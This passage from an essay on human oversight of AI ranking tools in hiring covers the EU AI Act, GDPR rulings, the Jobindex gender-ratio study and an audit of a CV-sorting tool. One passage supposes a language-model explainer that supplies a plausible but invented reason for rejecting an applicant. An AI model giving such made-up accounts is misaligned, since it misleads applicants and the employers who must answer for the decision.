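The tool by Zhang and Davis can't settle this objection because it detects inconsistency rather than error. A recruiter can also remove a conflict without learning anything, such as by raising the weight of the test from 0.50 to 0.54 and lowering the weight of experience by the same amount. Chloe then moves above Ben, and the formula appears to justify a preference the recruiter already had. The firm can make this harder by fixing the weights before anyone reads the files and requiring a written reason for each later change.

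It can also measure how consistent the recruiter's judgment is by having them order the same files again a few weeks later, with the files shuffled and the first order hidden. If Ben and Chloe swap places between the two attempts, the recruiter's disagreement with the ranker about them is weak evidence of a fault in the ranking. A stable preference for Chloe would be a better reason to investigate, but a biased recruiter can be just as consistent, so a second recruiter should order the files independently.

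## Human oversight of rankings in law and in hiring

A recruiter who has good reason to put Chloe above Ben needs the authority to overrule the list, the time to read both files, and access to every file, including those below the cutoff. Oversight also needs a record of what the recruiter changed and why, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a change corrected an error or was a favour to a candidate.

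*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a similar list by Sterz and others. On that list, overseers are effective only if they can intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, are in control of themselves (which an exhausted person may not be), and want to do the job properly. Of these, a conversational explainer mainly adds knowledge. It may also slow overseers down, as it did in the loan experiment.

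Giving people the authority to overrule a ranking doesn't by itself improve their decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often overruled hiring advice made worse hires on average. Some of those managers were probably overruling good advice, so frequent overrides are not a sign of good oversight.

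### Which rankings the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. But Zhao and Wei point out that this exception never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling includes automated processing that evaluates someone's performance at work, so a model that scores applicants almost certainly profiles them, even if it only suggests the order in which to read their applications.

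The firm's own formula may fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Jobindex's trained model and a chatbot that ranks résumés fit the definition much more clearly. Chloe could lose an interview because of a badly chosen weight in any of these systems, but only the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would clearly apply to all of them.

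The high-risk requirements do not bind recruiters yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them because, according to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were running late. Zhao and Wei, who checked the legal position on 2 September 2026, give 2 December 2027 as the new date for recruitment systems. The amendment also sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

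The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently.

### What Article 14 requires of the interface

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. It lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

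| The overseer must be able to | What a conversational explainer could contribute | What else the recruiter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Answers about the ranker and its known weaknesses | The developer's test results and records of many past lists |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Figures on how often the recruiter gave up their own choice | A first choice made before seeing the list |
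| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations that state what the user can't conclude from them | Explanations of positions as well as scores |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A rerun with a corrected rating | Permission to change the list, and a control that does it |
| Intervene or stop the system | At most, passing on a command | A stop control that works without the explainer |

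The explainer is best suited to helping recruiters interpret the ranking correctly. It does little to help them override the ranking or stop the system, because both depend on permissions. A recruiter can use the chat to establish that Ben's experience deserves a 7, but this changes nothing unless they can edit the rating, rerun the list and keep the result. If the software sends invitations automatically, the recruiter must also be able to stop them before Ben receives one.

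Article 26 places part of the responsibility on the employer, which the Act calls the deployer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per file or expressly requires a reason for each override. An employer could therefore buy an excellent explanation tool and still give its recruiters too little time to review each file.

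The Act uses the term automation bias for the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that it is the only cognitive bias mentioned in the legal text, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the causes of automation bias don't match how the Act divides responsibilities between developers and employers. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter handles.

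Awareness of the bias may not be enough to overcome it. Kaya and Bogers summarise an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI tool but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with a better one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". A recruiter may know that a good tool sometimes fails and still stop checking because it is usually right.

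If recruiters order a few files before seeing the ranking, an explainer could give them more specific feedback than a general warning. It could report how often they later switched to the ranker's order, and in how many of those cases the documents supported their original choice.

### What Chloe can ask the firm

Article 14 protects Chloe only indirectly, through the recruiter. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives rights to the affected person. It applies when an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

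An explainer connected only to the ranker can answer part of this, because it can report Chloe's ratings, score and third place but has no information about what the recruiter thought. If the recruiter read her file and rejected her because she had no experience with clients, that reason is a main element of the decision, and the recruiter has to supply it. A language model that gave a plausible reason instead would be making up the employer's reasoning.

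The role of the system can be an uncomfortable thing to report. For Chloe, an accurate reply might be:

> The software placed you third of five applicants. The firm interviewed the first two. Nobody opened your application.

An explainer would need a record of which files the recruiter opened to give this reply. It is unclear whether applicants can use the right under Article 86 before December 2027. The amendment postponed the high-risk classification, on which the right depends, until then, but the postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act.

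### When a score counts as the decision

If nobody opened Chloe's application, the firm may have a problem under the GDPR, which already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A recital gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. Such decisions need a specific justification, such as explicit consent. If the justification is consent or the needs of a contract, the person can also demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

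A firm could object that its software only calculates scores and that a person sends the invitations. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

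The German court had reported that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as making the decision and the bank would usually be unable to explain the score.

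Applying the judgment to hiring is an inference, but the situations are similar. If a vendor scores applicants and employers almost never interview anyone below the cutoff, the vendor's score may already be the decision. The judgment doesn't specify how heavily employers would have to rely on the score. Jobindex's recruiters ignored the recommendations on 37% of jobs and could always search for other people, so their reliance looks quite different from that of a firm that opens only two applicants' files.

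An explainer can't turn an automated decision into a human one. For that, the recruiter has to actually reconsider cases and sometimes decide differently. Explanations could even make this less likely, since people in the loan experiment agreed with the model more often when they had them. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection, but this doesn't show that the reviews were thorough.

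### What the explanation must convey

The Court addressed the content of explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so this judgment matters most if a ranking counts as an automated decision.

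According to the Court, the explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. It must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

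A conversational explainer could help meet several of these requirements. Chloe could ask what a weighted sum is, or ask again if she didn't understand. The suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which software can compute by rerunning the ranking with her test score at 9 instead of 8. It is harder to meet the requirement to explain the procedure "actually" applied. A language model's guess at the reasons, based on Chloe's file, doesn't describe the firm's procedure, however clear the guess is. When the ranker is itself a language model, the firm may have no stated procedure to describe beyond the instruction it typed.

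Explaining Chloe's position in a ranking is also difficult because it involves other people's data. The recruiter can properly learn that Ben has an 8 for experience and a 6 for references, but giving Chloe the same pairwise explanation would disclose Ben's ratings to a rival applicant. The firm could instead tell her that she needed a score above 7.1, although even this reveals the score of someone who got an interview. The Court ruled that a company wanting to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved. An explainer for applicants therefore needs different permissions from one for recruiters.

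### Files that nobody opens

Chloe can demand an explanation because she knows she applied, but the recruiter may not know she exists. People usually start at the top of a list and stop when they have enough candidates or run out of time, so the order of the list affects whom they examine even before they read any explanation. They then ask about the candidates whose names they have seen.

Zhao and Wei express the chance of an observed outcome as a product of the chances at each stage before it. In a simplified form:

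P(contact) = P(file opened) × P(contact | file opened)

Suppose two applicants are equally suitable, but one is ranked 5th and the other 80th. The recruiter opens 90% of the files ranked 5th and 4% of those ranked 80th, and contacts half of the suitable people whose files they open. The first applicant has a 45% chance of being contacted and the second a 2% chance. Even if a perfect explainer led the recruiter to contact every suitable person whose file they opened, the second applicant's chance would rise only to 4%.

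A Jobindex recruiter sees about 106 CVs per job, most of them only as short summaries in the search results, and opens about 24. These figures show how little of the available material a person can look at, and how much depends on what the software presents to them. They don't measure how many good candidates recruiters miss, because most people in the company's database are unsuitable for any given job.

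Unopened files can also distort the next ranker. If a firm trains it on records of which candidates were contacted, a candidate whose file nobody opened may be counted as rejected. Zhao and Wei recommend treating such outcomes as missing.

An explainer can't correct this if it only answers questions, but it could also bring up applicants the recruiter hasn't asked about. In the five-applicant list, it could report that nobody has opened Chloe's file and that one more point on any rating would get her an interview. In a long list, it could show the recruiter a few randomly chosen files from far below the cutoff.

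### Recruiters with and without the list

Kaya and Bogers studied how human involvement at Jobindex affects the balance between women and men. Their data cover about 1.35 million contacts with candidates from April 2023 to July 2025. They compared jobs where recruiters ignored the model's recommendations, jobs where recruiters used the recommendations before searching further, and a hypothetical version in which the software automatically contacted its top candidates.

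The measure is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, divided by the corresponding share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. If recruiters contact 1% of the women and 1.25% of the men, the ratio is 0.8. The table also gives the ratio for candidates whom recruiters only saw in the results or whose CVs they opened.

| Candidates | Recruiters who ignored the list | Model alone | Recruiters who used the list |
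|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the results | 0.687 | – | 0.734 |
| Opened | 0.693 | – | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.854 |

Women were underrepresented in every case, but least when recruiters used the list and then searched for themselves. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is fairer than either the human or the model alone. They report an advantage of 0.063 over recruiters who ignored the list, but the published averages differ by 0.041. The larger figure matches the difference between searches after using the list (0.876) and searches without it (0.813).

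The comparison between the two groups of recruiters is weak evidence that using the list caused the gap of 0.041. Recruiters chose for each job whether to use the list, often based on the job's apparent difficulty and its industry. The ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so a different mix of jobs could explain the gap. The main measure also has a limitation, because it compares candidates with everyone whose CV was online rather than with those qualified for the job.

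A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. In jobs where recruiters used the list, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters therefore made the selection more balanced, and their own searches afterwards made it more balanced still. The paper describes no explanations of the recommendations, so the recruiters apparently did this by judging CVs and searching beyond the list, both of which require access to candidates the model didn't favour.

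Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time per job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this could explain why the ratios vary from month to month, though they didn't test it. They found no sign that balanced selections were less successful with candidates. Jobs with a higher ratio had very slightly more positive responses, but the ratio explained less than half a percent of the variation in responses.

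Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters. It stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021, so the researchers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. A firm that hides a characteristic from recruiters still needs data on it to check the results for bias. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows employers using high-risk systems to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

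### A tool that only sets the reading order

AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic jobs, has a CV sorter that only suggests the order in which a hiring committee reads applications. The committee is supposed to read them all. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited the sorter in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*. The tool first scores each CV by its similarity to the job advertisement. Once committee members have labelled at least three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, it trains a small model on those labels and reorders the CVs after each new label. It deletes the model at the end of the session.

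The researchers tested the sorter on 300 artificial CVs, half of them relevant, in four tiers of quality. To find 95% of the relevant candidates, a committee would have to read 49% of the pile if the trained tool sorted it, 63% if the tool had no labels to learn from, and 95% if the order were arbitrary. Even a perfect order would require reading about 47.5%. These figures come from simulations and runs of the software, not from real committees.

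In the audit, the researchers first found that the language model that wrote the CVs had made the stronger ones longer, so sorting by length put all 75 top-tier candidates first. They generated a new set with a common length limit, and the tool still came close to the best possible reading depth. But in this set, counting mentions of the publication venues named in the advertisement separated the tiers almost perfectly. A good result on artificial CVs may therefore show only that a tool relies on a shortcut in the data.

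A second problem was that the tool shows reviewers how well its four priority tiers agree with their labels, and this figure could mislead them. Measured against the known tiers, agreement rose from 0.27 after 12 labels to 0.92 after 60, then fell to 0.87 after 120. A committee could conclude that its extra work had made the tool worse, although the order's correlation with the true tiers had hardly changed, from 0.950 after 24 labels to 0.954 after 120.

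The agreement figure fell because it depends on the model's confidence. The tool calculates the probability that a CV is relevant, converts it to a score, and assigns tiers at fixed cutoffs. If a CV's adjusted probability rises from 0.70 to 0.80, its score rises from 70 to 78 and crosses the top tier's cutoff of 75, even if every CV keeps its place in the order. The two middle tiers held 96% of CVs after 24 labels and 41% after 120. An explainer that reported the lower agreement would mislead the committee unless it also explained that the order was as good as before.

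The tool's suggestions for which CVs to label also increased the amount a committee would have to read. A button suggested the next CV to label, and originally it chose the one the model was least certain about. After 120 labels chosen this way, a committee would have to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant candidates, compared with 69% for labels chosen at random and 65% with no labels at all. Only about 22 of the 120 labelled CVs were relevant, so the committee still had to find another 121. Labelling the uncertain cases did help the model avoid overlooking relevant people, but AcademicTransfer changed the button to suggest CVs from across the whole range of scores.

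A more capable language model helped only at the start. Before any labels, a commercial embedding model raised the correlation with the true tiers from 0.66 to 0.80 in a subset of CVs of similar length. After 24 labels on the full set, it was no better than the original model. A model that runs on the platform's own computers gave a similar early gain without sending applicants' CVs to another company.

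The sorter sets only the reading order if the committee reads every CV, but if members stop after 50, the order also determines who gets no consideration. The tool prompts members to look again when their label strongly conflicts with its score, which can help catch their mistakes or the model's. But it gives no prompt when the members and the model both underrate the same person, whose file may be near the bottom of the pile.

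### Ties, missing facts and handing over

A ranker normally ranks every candidate, however weak the evidence. Zhao and Wei propose an interface that recommends someone only when the evidence is sufficient and the candidates are far enough apart. Otherwise, the interface should show a tie, request a missing fact or leave the decision to a person.

Ben and Chloe are an obvious tie, but someone has to decide how small a difference in score counts as a tie. Suppose Ben's experience should be a 7. Two of the ten pairs in the original list are then wrong, because Ben is ranked above Chloe and Dev. The table shows what happens when small differences count as ties.

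| Largest gap that counts as a tie | Pairs the interface puts in order | Pairs in the wrong order | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Zhao and Wei recommend reporting a system's coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases, with serious errors counting for more. Here the error rate falls to zero as coverage falls from 100% to 60%. But at 0.2, the interface determines only that Ana is ahead of Chloe and Dev and that Eva is last, so the recruiter still has to decide who gets the interviews.

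Ties can also be awkward to display. At 0.1, Ben ties with Chloe and Chloe ties with Dev, but Ben ranks above Dev, so the three can't all share second place. The interface has to show which pairs are tied.

Asking for a missing fact is useful when the answer could change the outcome. If Chloe's reference is missing and the software treats it as a zero, she scores 5.8 and falls to fourth. Zhao and Wei recommend marking each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown, so that a missing document doesn't look like a bad one. The interface should then ask for Chloe's reference, but it needn't ask for Eva's, because she would rank last even if her reference scored 10.

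Zhao and Wei's review proposes that when the system hands a case to a person, a record should be kept of the evidence, the filters, the suggested action, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. For Ben, the record might show that the recruiter changed his experience from 8 to 7 after reading his CV, reran the list and invited Chloe. The reviewer should be able to request information, overrule the system or stop it, and the software should not send a rejection just because it has recommended one. Zhao and Wei present this as a design to test, ideally against ordinary review with the same amount of staff time. They would also check whether the system hands over cases from different groups at similar rates.

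### What overseers ask for

Faas and colleagues held four workshops to ask twelve computer scientists and psychologists with marking experience what would help them oversee an AI system. Participants had 20 minutes to check a language model's marks for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most started marking everything again themselves, which all four groups found inefficient. One participant said they fell back into old habits because the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam.

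The participants wanted a clear role, information about the AI's strengths and reasoning, work that made a difference, and contact with colleagues or with the AI itself. Three of the four groups wanted the AI to appear as a colleague they could discuss its marks with, which supports the case for a conversational explainer. The researchers warn that a human-like AI may increase bias. The study recorded experiences and ideas but didn't measure how many errors people caught, and marking, unlike hiring, has a sample solution.

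One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about only taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and found the work more satisfying. A recruiter could similarly look for wrongly rejected candidates by starting just below the cutoff, with Chloe and Dev.

The groups also designed their own interfaces, and most of their ideas would suit a ranking. They sorted cases so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones, and some added reminders to stop after a certain time. Two groups left out a button for accepting each result because it would encourage people to mark everything again. In hiring, leaving out the button would save time, but a candidate's unchanged position could then mean either that the recruiter agreed with it or that nobody looked. The firm could distinguish the two by automatically recording which files the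 recruiter opened, without asking for approval of each one.
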